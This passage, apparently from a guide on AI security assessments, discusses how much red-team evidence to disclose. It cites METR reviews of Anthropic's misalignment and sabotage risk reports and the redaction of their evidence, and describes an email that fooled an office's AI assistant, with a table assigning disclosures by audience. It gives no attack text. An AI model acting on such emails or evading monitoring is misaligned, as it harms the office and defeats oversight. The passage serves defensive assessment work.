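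Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that AI companies' safety claims are ready for this kind of checking. Cotra argues that the companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of advanced AI are too general for anyone to verify or disprove, and that third parties should first produce much more evidence. An assessor can check the permit office's claims in an afternoon, however, because they concern only a few permissions and addresses.

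### How much to disclose

The more complete a report is, the more useful it is to an attacker. The permit office and the vendor both have good reason to withhold details, the office to keep the text of its successful emails from the public and the vendor to keep its defences from competitors. But people who see only part of the evidence may reach a different conclusion from those who see all of it.

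METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based on the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

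The review concerned misalignment, not attacks by outsiders, and Jurkovic and colleagues described it as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on the internal report and did not examine Anthropic's systems. The review is still good evidence that redaction can change a reader's view of a safeguard, but it does not show that Anthropic withheld the examples for that purpose.

Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it removed nothing. It did redact a later report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers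 move faster.

For that project, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted information. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the hidden evidence, but they know which conclusions they have to take on trust. METR had also disclosed an earlier case in which its access to evidence was less direct. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered an unredacted report and included a synopsis of what Anthropic planned to remove from the public version.

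Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies could then copy one another's safety methods, outside scientists could form their own views, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators were competent. Cotra accepts limits to this. METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face included an appendix on methods, but not its prompts or code.

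These benefits are weaker for a single office's open weakness. Scientists would learn little from the exact email that fooled one assistant, while an attacker could use it the same day. The office can give each group of readers what it needs:

| Reader | What to provide | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Red team and independent assessor | Everything, including logs and working attacks | Nothing relevant to the test |
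| Authorizing official | All findings, success rates, untested paths and a random sample of attempts | Nothing the official asks for |
| Vendor | Attacks that affect its product, with steps to reproduce them | The office's documents and unrelated findings |
| Partner agencies | Risks that depend on their settings, such as forwarding | Working attacks that do not affect them |
| Public | When the office tested, which attackers it considered, and what kinds of evidence it withheld | Working attacks and details of open routes |

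The system owner should not decide alone what to remove, because a redaction that hides an attack can also hide a mistake. The office can have its independent assessor compare the full and shortened reports and state in the shortened one whether any conclusion depends on removed evidence. If the office hires an outside red team, it can write the team's right to make that statement into the rules of engagement, before anyone knows what the test will find.
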